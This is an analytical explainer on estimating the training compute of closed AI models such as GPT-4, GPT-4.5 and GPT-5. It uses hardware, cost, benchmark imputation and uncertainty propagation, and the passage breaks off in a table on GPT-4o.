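Chips fall short of their peak because they sit idle waiting for data from memory or other chips, and because of breakdowns. *GPT-4 Tokens* attributes GPT-4's low utilisation partly to an "absurd number of failures" that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model.

Epoch's guide gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a later Epoch analysis, assume only 15% to 35% for pre-training. For GPT-4's reported chips and an average of 95 days, the two ranges give:

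| Utilisation | Training compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| 15% | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 30% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 35% | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |

At 15%, GPT-4's training compute would be just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while at 50% it would be more than three times the threshold.

Denain and Wu used the lower range for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI's newer name), which they assumed trained on Nvidia's H800. This chip has the same peak speed as the H100, but Denain and Wu expected lower utilisation because its memory and its connections to other chips are slower. For an American developer with unrestricted chips, 30% to 50% is still the better starting point.

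DeepSeek-V3, trained on H800s, gives a rough check. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours and, by the 6ND rule, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. That is 35% of the 16-bit peak, at the top of Denain and Wu's range. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, which has twice the peak speed, and utilisation measured against that peak was about 17%. A utilisation figure is therefore useful only if the peak speed it refers to is also given.

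Reinforcement learning (RL) lowers average utilisation further, because the model spends much of its time generating text, which uses little of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for RL in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. If a developer spends a third of its chip-hours on RL at 10% utilisation and the rest on pre-training at 40%, the average is 30%. An analyst who assumed 40% throughout would overestimate the total compute by a third.

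### From dollars to FLOP

If a developer reveals what a training run cost, an analyst can work out the chip-hours from the rental price of the chips:

training compute = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Epoch used this method for Mistral Large, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral AI. It combined the known training cost with prices from the cloud company Scaleway to estimate the model's training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

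The cost figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is much vaguer. After the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote about the model, Anthropic told him that it had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025).

Epoch converts the cost into a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵. The following illustrative inputs, all for H100s training with 16-bit numbers, come close to those three values:

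| Training cost | Price per H100-hour | Utilisation | Training compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $3.00 | 30% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| $50 million | $2.00 | 40% | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| $80 million | $1.50 | 50% | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |

In the middle row, $50 million pays for 25 million chip-hours, or 9 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. Multiplying by 989 trillion operations per second and by 40% gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

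Each input varies by at most a factor of three, but together they spread the result over a factor of nine. Training with 8-bit numbers could double the top value to 1.9 × 10²⁶. Anthropic's statement that the model was not in the 10²⁶ class rules out that higher value, so the statement limits the top of the range more than the cost does.

When a developer states a model's "cost", it may also mean either the final training run or everything it spent on developing the model. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with companies' total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6% of this spending for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. Someone who mistook the total for the cost of the final runs would overestimate the runs' compute by a factor of 4 to 10. Anthropic's phrase "to train" suggests that it meant the final run, but it may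 have included other development spending.

The age of the chips also matters. *GPT-4 Tokens* claims that 8,192 H100s could repeat GPT-4's pre-training in about 55 days for roughly $21 million, a third of the leaked cost of the original run. That would require 56% utilisation, so the real saving is probably smaller, but the same budget still buys considerably more compute on newer chips. An analyst therefore needs to know when the developer trained the model and on which chips.

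### Benchmark imputation

When a developer reveals nothing about its hardware or spending, its model's test scores are still public. Models with more training compute generally score higher, so an analyst can estimate a model's compute from its scores, using models of known compute as the reference. Epoch calls this benchmark imputation, and does it in four steps:

1. It collects scores on tests such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GPQA (difficult science questions), both for models of known compute and for the undisclosed model.
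2. For each benchmark, it fits a curve that relates scores to training compute.
3. It finds the point on each curve where the score equals that of the undisclosed model, and reads off the compute.
4. It takes the median of the results from all the benchmarks, so that one unusual score has little effect.

The curve is a sigmoid, which is shaped like a stretched S. Weak models score little better than guessing, then scores rise with compute, and finally they level off near the maximum. A common form is

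score = a + (b − a) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, a is the score from guessing, b is the highest possible score, m is the midpoint of the curve and k is its steepness. Solving for x gives

x = m + (1/k) × ln((score − a) ÷ (b − score))

As the score approaches the maximum, b − score approaches zero, and small differences in score produce large differences in estimated compute. On a hypothetical test with a guessing score of 25%, a maximum of 100% and a k of 2, a rise from 80% to 82% raises the estimated compute by 18%, but a rise from 95% to 97% raises it by 86%. Tests that the best models have nearly mastered are therefore of little use for estimating those models' compute.

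The estimate also depends on the choice of reference models, because developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute. A curve based on old, inefficient models would overestimate the compute of newer ones. For the closed models of 2024, Epoch used only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It fitted a curve to the Llama 3 models alone, then included other models that scored above this curve for their compute.

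The same problem recurs with each new generation of models. Epoch didn't apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because it came out later than the other models, and progress in the meantime would have made the estimate of its training compute too high.

### Testing the method on models of known compute

To test the method, Epoch removed models of known compute from the reference set and estimated them as if they were undisclosed. In the last three rows of the table, it removed the whole Llama 3 family at once:

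| Model removed | True compute, in FLOP | Estimate, in FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6× too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1× too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9× too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5× too low |
| Llama 3 8B (family removed) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1× too low |
| Llama 3 70B (family removed) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2× too high |
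| Llama 3.1 405B (family removed) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2× too high |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. This is respectable for a method that uses no information about how a developer trained its model, but the estimate is based on only seven tests of six open models.

DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model, is the most worrying case. It scored unusually high for the little compute used to train it, so the method overestimated that compute. The leading closed developers may well be at least as efficient as DeepSeek. If they are, the estimates for their models are too high as a group, and taking the median over many benchmarks doesn't help, because an efficient model does better on most of them.

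Epoch used this method to estimate the training compute of several well-known models, including Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If either estimate is 2.2 times too high, that model falls below the EU's threshold.

Imputation gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is compatible with a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". However, the wording is as vague as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so any estimate between about 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would have been compatible with it.

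### Reasoning models and circular arguments

Epoch doesn't use imputation for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These steps use extra compute when the model runs and raise its scores, so the curves for ordinary models don't apply.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the training techniques behind reasoning models let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. Imputation could therefore overestimate a reasoning model's compute by about the same factor. Epoch calls the number rough, and it varies between benchmarks.

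Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives no compute figure for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch included them because each probably builds on a large non-reasoning model and because OpenAI and Google had enough chips to train at that scale. Most leading models since 2025 reason before answering, so the method now works mainly for older models.

Epoch also warns against using imputed compute figures to study how compute affects scores. A model with imputed compute lies close to the fitted curve by construction, so including it makes the relationship look tighter than it is. It can also hide progress in training methods, because a more efficient model is mistaken for one trained with more compute. Researchers can filter out these entries using the estimation method field in Epoch's database.

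### Gemini 1.0 Ultra: combining hardware and scores

Epoch used both hardware and benchmark evidence to estimate the training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini*, the company trained Ultra on a large fleet of its own TPUv4 chips across multiple data centres. Google groups these chips into "SuperPods" of 4,096, but didn't disclose how many chips it used or for how long.

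Outside reports put the fleet at about 57,000 chips (14 SuperPods) to 77,000 chips. A TPUv4 peaks at 275 trillion FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation the smaller fleet would do 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month and the larger one 2.2 × 10²⁵. The biggest unknown is the length of the run. If it lasted two to five months, it would have taken between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch combined the hardware evidence with benchmark imputation and estimated training compute at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it labels "Low-precision". At 40% utilisation, the smaller fleet would need about three months to perform this much computation and the larger one about ten weeks, both of which are plausible.

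The two methods complement each other because their errors have different sources. Hardware estimates depend on how many chips Google used and for how long, while imputation depends on how efficiently Google turned compute into benchmark scores. If the estimates roughly agree, a shared error is unlikely to explain it. This is not true of the two GPT-4 calculations, which both rely on the same leak.

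### GPT-4.5: when hardware and scores disagree

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is harder to estimate. Epoch's list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores, which is only three times the figure for GPT-4. Epoch's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending starts from hardware instead and implies a much larger run. It uses ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days, with the ends of each range meant as the 10th and 90th percentiles.

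Epoch used these inputs to estimate the cost of the run, but they also give its compute. The middle row of the table uses the geometric means of the two ranges:

| H100s | Days | At 30% utilisation | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 90 | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 63,000 | 122 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 165 | 4.2 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.1 × 10²⁶ |

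Only one of the nine results, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is below 10²⁶ FLOP. It assumes the smallest cluster, the shortest run and a utilisation of 21%.

The chip count comes from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and from a third party's estimate. This may not have been the only site. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company needed more compute than one cluster could provide and was "aiming for another 10x jump". Ten times GPT-4's compute would be 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the middle of the table. Tootoonchian may have been counting efficiency gains as well as raw compute, in which case the increase in raw compute would be smaller.

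Epoch's article on GPT-5 uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for pre-training GPT-4.5. A footnote suggests that the true cost was slightly below that of xAI's Grok 4, which was about $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $200 million pays for 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million for 3.6 × 10²⁶.

The hardware figure deserves more weight than the imputed one. Epoch writes that it has more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and the length of the run than about its FLOP. GPT-4.5 also seems to have been larger than any model in the held-out test, so imputing its compute meant extending the curves beyond the data. If the true value was 2.6 × 10²⁶, the imputed value was too low by a factor of 4, a large error but within the 90% interval from that test. For GPT-4.5, a range of 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is more defensible than any centred on 6.4 × 10²⁵.

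### Working back to parameters and tokens

A compute estimate, C, also limits which parameter and token counts can go together. An analyst can guess the number of active parameters, N, and calculate the number of training tokens, D, from D = C ÷ 6N. To judge whether the result is believable, the analyst can compare it with the 15 to 40 trillion tokens that well-resourced open developers have used and the rough ceiling of 160 trillion.

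xAI's Grok 3 is a good test because it has a figure for both compute and size. Epoch estimates its compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Musk has given its size as 3 trillion parameters, presumably in total. The required token count depends on how many of them are active:

| Assumed design of Grok 3 | Active parameters | Training tokens needed |
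|---|---|---|
| As sparse as DeepSeek-V3 (5.5% active) | 165 billion | 465 trillion |
| As sparse as the leaked GPT-4 (16%) | 480 billion | 160 trillion |
| Dense | 3 trillion | 26 trillion |

If Grok 3 were as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, it would have needed more than ten times as many training tokens as any well-known open model used. Unless xAI repeated its data very often, at least one input to this estimate must be wrong. Grok 3 may use a much larger share of its weights for each token, or the compute estimate may be too high. If the true compute were a third of Epoch's figure, the sparse design would need 155 trillion tokens, which is just about possible.

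The same check casts doubt on the lowest size estimates for Claude Opus. Epoch's speculative estimate for Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. To use 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic would have needed about 390 trillion training tokens if the model had 64 billion active parameters, the lowest figure from comparisons of serving speed, or 38 trillion if it had 650 billion, the highest estimate. At the bottom of Epoch's range, a model with 64 billion active parameters would have needed only 130 trillion tokens, so the check makes that size unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The speed comparisons were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which may differ in size from Opus 4.

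The check catches only large mistakes, because errors in C and N multiply. If C is three times too high and N is half its true value, the calculated D is six times too high. D also comes out too high if C includes reinforcement learning, which trains the model on text it generated itself, not on the pre-training data.

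## Combining the evidence into one range: GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without giving its size, token count or training compute. On the launch page, OpenAI wrote only that it had trained the model on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers. That year, Epoch AI combined separate guesses about the model's size, data and reinforcement learning, each with its own error, to estimate that the training took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

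"GPT-5" is also the name of a system rather than a single model. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* explains that a router sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model with different weights. There are also smaller "mini" and "nano" versions, but the estimates below are for the full-size model.

### Epoch's estimate, link by link

**Size.** Epoch assumed that GPT-5 has about 100 billion active parameters, based on its price and speed and on comparable models such as xAI's Grok 2, which has 115 billion. The price would also fit a much larger model. OpenAI charged $0.62 per million input tokens for requests that could wait, while the chip time to process those tokens with 100 billion active parameters would cost only about $0.11 on H100s. If OpenAI made no profit, $0.62 would cover the chip time for about 560 billion active parameters.

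**Data.** Epoch assumed at least 30 trillion training tokens, in line with the larger open models, and possibly several times more.

With 100 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training. Epoch's median is higher, near 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because 30 trillion tokens is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. At 100 billion parameters, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to 50 trillion tokens.

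**Post-training.** Reinforcement learning (RL) brings the total to about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so RL would account for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two thirds as much as pre-training.

A claim from the chip industry allows a partial check on the pre-training figure of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o. If they are right, GPT-5's main pre-training run was GPT-4o's. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its benchmark scores, and gives a range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ in its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending. Both are compatible with the pre-training figure.

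The claim must be incomplete, though. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, GPT-5's knowledge extends to 30 September 2024, more than four months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. OpenAI must at least have continued training the old base model on newer text, which would have added some compute.

### Why reinforcement learning doesn't fit the 6ND rule

The 6ND rule assumes that the training text already exists. In RL, the model writes the text it learns from by attempting a problem, usually many times, and a program or another model grades the attempts. Writing these attempts takes forward passes that the rule doesn't include.

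Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes the usual 6, so each token used for training takes at least 8. If the developer trains on only a quarter of the tokens the model generates, each token used for training takes 4 × 2 + 6 = 14. Multiplying the number of training tokens by 6N would underestimate the compute by a quarter at 8 FLOP per parameter and by more than half at 14.

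At 8 FLOP per parameter, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL means that a model with 100 billion active parameters wrote about 25 trillion tokens, half as many as it would have read in pre-training. That would have taken a lot of chip time, because chips work inefficiently when they generate text:

| Stage | Compute, in FLOP | Assumed utilisation | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3 × 10²⁵ | 40% | 21 million |
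| RL | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10% | 56 million |

The RL stage would take 23 days on 100,000 H100s, which is feasible for OpenAI. But RL would have cost more than twice as much as pre-training while using fewer FLOP, so a developer's spending on RL can overstate RL's share of the training compute.

Developers rarely publish that share. The available figures, mostly outsiders' estimates, vary widely:

| Model or period | Post-training compute relative to pre-training | Source |
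|---|---|---|
| Most language models until late 2024 | about 1% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's o-series, up to early 2025 (RL only) | 1% to 30% | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch | probably under 5% | Kourabi and Patel |
| Alibaba's Qwen models, around the start of 2026 | about 5% | Kourabi and Patel |

*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied, gives a much higher figure. It reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than pre-training the base model took. The post concludes that frontier developers in general now use more compute on post-training than on pre-training, but one coding model is weak evidence for that.

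A share of 1% to 10% is a reasonable guess for early 2025. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, the share would have reached 10% to 100% by the time OpenAI finished GPT-5 in the summer. The two thirds implied by Epoch's total is towards the top of this range.

GPT-5's performance can't show how much RL compute was used to train it. In another article, Epoch AI describes the data on how RL scales as thin and argues that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. A later model could therefore be much better without much more RL compute.

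### Synthetic data and teacher models

OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on generated text. If a larger model wrote some of it, it is unclear how much of the larger model's compute belongs in GPT-5's total. Epoch AI raises this question without settling it. There are at least three ways to count:

- Leave out the teacher model entirely. Most estimates do this, usually because nothing is known about the teacher.
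- Include the compute for writing the text. A teacher with 500 billion active parameters that wrote 10 trillion tokens would use 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of Epoch's total for GPT-5.
- Include the training of the teacher as well. If the teacher were GPT-4.5, which probably took over 10²⁶ FLOP to train, this would at least triple GPT-5's total.

The teacher model may also belong to another company. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Claude's answers were generated on Anthropic's chips, so estimates based on MiniMax's spending or hardware would leave out that compute.

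Developers seem to recognise the issue. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei discussed the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he added that its training had not involved a larger or more expensive model.

Epoch AI's database includes a base model's pre-training compute in the total for every model built on it. If o1, o3 and GPT-5 all use GPT-4o's base, the compute used to train that base counts in full for each of them, although OpenAI trained it only once. This makes sense for describing a single model, but adding up the totals for all of OpenAI's models would count the same run several times.

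### How errors combine

Suppose an analyst knows N (active parameters) within a factor of 2 and D (training tokens) within a factor of 3, both as 90% intervals. The product would be off by a factor of 6 if both estimates were at their limits in the same direction, but this is unlikely if the errors are independent.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the spread of a sum of independent errors is the square root of the sum of their squares. If F_N and F_D are the two factors, the factor for the product is

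F = exp(√((ln F_N)² + (ln F_D)²))

For factors of 2 and 3, the squares of the natural logs are 0.48 and 1.21. They add up to 1.69, whose square root is 1.30, so the analyst knows the product within a factor of e^1.30, or about 3.7.

Because the errors are squared, the largest one accounts for most of the combined error. A third input known to within a factor of 1.5 would raise the combined factor only from 3.7 to 3.9. Analysts can narrow the range most by improving their least certain input, which for closed models is usually the token count.

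### When the errors are related

The errors in N and D are often negatively correlated. With a given compute budget, a developer can train a small model on many tokens or a large one on fewer. For example, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough for 50 billion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, or for 200 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens. An analyst who overestimates the size of an overtrained model therefore tends to underestimate its token count, and the two errors partly cancel.

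Statisticians measure such a relationship with a correlation coefficient, ρ, which ranges from −1 to 1. The formula gains one term:

F = exp(√((ln F_N)² + (ln F_D)² + 2ρ × ln F_N × ln F_D))

With the same factors of 2 and 3, it gives:

| Correlation between errors in N and D | Product known within |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5× |
| −0.5 | 2.6× |
| 0 | 3.7× |
| +0.5 | 4.8× |
| +1 | 6.0× |

The right correlation between N and D depends on how the analyst estimated them. If D comes from a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, any error in N carries over to D and the correlation is positive. If hardware evidence limits the compute budget, the correlation is negative. If D comes from comparable open models, the correlation is probably close to zero, since their token counts depend little on model size. A correlation of −0.5 for GPT-5 may therefore be optimistic.

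### A small Monte Carlo simulation

The formulas work for products but not for sums, and RL compute has to be added to pre-training compute. Analysts handle such cases with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

A simple version for GPT-5 needs three inputs:

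| Input | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 50 to 200 billion |
| Training tokens | 50 trillion | 17 to 150 trillion |
| RL compute as a share of pre-training | 32% | 10% to 100% |

All three have a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A value twice the median is then as likely as one half the median, which suits quantities that people know only within a factor. The intervals are illustrative, not Epoch's own. Each draw gives a total of 6ND × (1 + RL share), as in these five examples:

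| Active parameters | Training tokens | RL share | Total compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 billion | 65 trillion | 39% | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 130 billion | 24 trillion | 18% | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 105 billion | 110 trillion | 55% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 60 billion | 42 trillion | 80% | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 170 billion | 56 trillion | 25% | 7.1 × 10²⁵ |

With enough draws, the results settle at the following values:

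| Errors in N and D | Median, in FLOP | 90% interval, in FLOP | Chance of more than 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 14% |
| Correlation of −0.5 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 8% |

The median is slightly below Epoch's 5 × 10²⁵ because the simulation assumes less RL. GPT-5 very probably exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The chance that it didn't is about 4% if the errors are independent and 1% if they are correlated.

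The RL share varies by a factor of ten but adds little to the overall uncertainty, because the total stays between 1.1 and 2 times the pre-training compute. The token count adds far more. If the errors are independent, the total is known to within a factor of 3.8. Knowing the exact parameter count would reduce this to 3.1, while knowing the exact token count would reduce it to 2.1.

Denain and Wu used the same technique, with 50,000 draws, to estimate what MiniMax and Z.ai spent on their final training runs. Their uncertain inputs included chip utilisation and the price per chip-hour. In each draw, they applied the same pre-training utilisation rate and the same price to every model, because both depend mainly on the chips and the market at the time, not on the individual model.

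This choice greatly affects the uncertainty of a total. With their ranges for pre-training, the combined cost of ten equally large runs would be uncertain by a factor of about 2. If the simulation drew separate values for each run, high and low errors would cancel and the factor would shrink to about 1.3. That range would be too narrow if the same mistake affects all ten runs.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

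Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. OpenAI's usual hundredfold increase in compute per version number would have made GPT-5 its largest training run yet.

When post-training used only a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, a developer could triple it with little extra compute. From about September 2024, new reasoning techniques based on RL made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training. Epoch roughly estimates that OpenAI could therefore match GPT-4.5's overall performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

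Applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself could have produced an even better model, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. RL needs many trial runs and a large supply of well-designed tasks, and both the trials and the training take longer with a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much RL as it could on a smaller model. The smaller model was also cheaper to run, though Epoch is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

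The simulation supports Epoch's conclusion. If 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a 90% interval for GPT-4.5, and the errors in the two estimates are independent, the chance that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 is about 97%.

This comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch also expected the dip to be temporary. Once RL takes as much compute as pre-training, tripling it requires a lot more compute, and Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

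### A rival estimate twelve times higher

A calculation that appeared in online discussions after GPT-5's release reaches a far larger total. It accepts that GPT-5 is fairly small but assumes that OpenAI trained it for much longer:

1. A model with about 250 billion active parameters and 1 to 2 trillion in total would have been compute-optimal for the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP available to some developers in 2023, with 31 trillion tokens.
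2. In 2024, OpenAI had about ten times as much compute. It kept the same model size and used ten times as many tokens, about 310 trillion.
3. Pre-training then took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% of the 8-bit peak speed, that is about 175 million H100-hours, or two and a half months on 100,000 chips.
4. RL took as much chip time again. At about a quarter of the utilisation, it added roughly 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

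| | Epoch's estimate | Rival estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 250 billion | 2.5× |
| Training tokens | about 50 trillion | 310 trillion | 6× |
| Pre-training, in FLOP | 3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 16× |
| RL, in FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 6× |
| Total, in FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 12× |

The estimates disagree mainly about the token count, which depends on whether a small model implies a small training run. Epoch assumes that OpenAI used about as much text as other well-resourced developers, or a few times more. The rival estimate assumes that OpenAI used the full capacity of its new cluster by overtraining the model. GPT-5's speed and price don't show which assumption is right, because they are evidence only about the parameter count.

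OpenAI's spending on compute is consistent with both the higher and the lower estimate for GPT-5. OpenAI spent around $8 billion on training compute while developing the model, and one argument for the higher estimate is that a cheap final run would leave most of that money unexplained. But final runs made up only about 10% of its spending on research and development compute in 2024, so most of the money could have gone to other work. The same share of the $9 billion projected for 2025 would be about $0.9 billion for all final runs together. The higher estimate implies a cost of $0.7 billion to $1 billion for GPT-5 alone, which would be most or all of that amount.

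OpenAI also had enough hardware for a run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, judging by estimates from Josh You of Epoch AI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes him as estimating that the company had around 500,000 GPUs and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them.

The strongest evidence against the rival estimate is that it requires 310 trillion tokens of text, about twice the rough ceiling of 160 trillion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which supporters can cite as another heavily overtrained model, was probably trained on only 50 to 100 trillion.

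Kourabi and Patel's claim about GPT-4o's base model would also count against the rival estimate. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Epoch AI thinks the GPT-4.5 run on the large Arizona cluster probably began only that month. If GPT-5 uses GPT-4o's base, most of its pre-training happened before OpenAI could have used that cluster. The analyst who made the rival estimate later wrote that GPT-4o's base probably also became GPT-5.1, and put the compute available for training that base at about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about a third of the analyst's earlier pre-training figure but still six times Epoch's.

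Epoch's reading is therefore more likely, but the simulation above gives it too much weight. The simulated chance of 310 trillion or more tokens is about 1 in 300, but only because the inputs are based on the assumption that OpenAI's token count was similar to other developers'. An analyst can correct for this by giving the rival estimate some weight. If that estimate has a 10% chance of being right to within a factor of 2, the median rises only from 4.1 × 10²⁵ to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the top of the 90% interval rises from 1.6 × 10²⁶ to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the chance that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 falls from 97% to just under 90%.

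## How far the estimates agree, and how reliable they are

A range like the one for GPT-5 depends on a chain of assumptions, but people who use Epoch AI's database usually see only a single figure and a one-word grade.

### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch uses three grades. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, each has stood for a 90% interval, a range meant to contain the true value nine times in ten:

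| Grade | 90% interval | Range for an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3× | 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | within 10× | 2.0 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | within about 31× | 6.5 × 10²³ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI grades a record Confident if the developer reported all the details, or if the only gap is something like utilisation, which varies little between large runs. Bigger gaps lower the grade to Likely. A record is Speculative if its figure depends almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported inputs, such as GPT-4's chips and training time. Epoch's graphs mark these models with a small question mark. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists typical reasons for the mark, including leaked sources, partial hardware details and statements as vague as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

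Epoch gives each record a single confidence grade for training compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on the least certain value it has filled in. A model with a well-supported compute figure but a guessed dataset size is therefore graded Speculative, and a reader who needs only the compute figure would assume too wide a range for it. Blank fields don't count, so the same record without the guess would get a better grade.

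Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which dates from mid-2025, uses other labels. It marks nine of its 33 models "High-precision", 14 "Low-precision" and ten "Speculative", without defining the terms. They don't match the database grades:

- GLM-4 is High-precision on the list, but Epoch's researcher graded its database entry Likely, because the parameter count came from an unsourced guess.
- GPT-4 is Low-precision on the list, but Epoch's documentation uses it as an example of a Speculative estimate.
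- Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Low-precision, although Epoch's range for it, 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, extends only about 3× either way. That would fit the Confident grade.
- Claude Opus 4 is Speculative, with a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The database grade of that name would mean 4.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁷.

Where Epoch gives an explicit range, as it does for the two Claude models, the range is a better guide than either label.

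### GPT-4o by every method

Outsiders have applied nearly every method to GPT-4o, so comparing their estimates for it shows how well the methods agree. Two of the estimates come from tests of what the model remembers, one by Li (2026) in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and the other by Nikolić.

| Evidence | Result for GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Remark by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | about 600 billion parameters |
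| Speed and price | about 200 billion in total |
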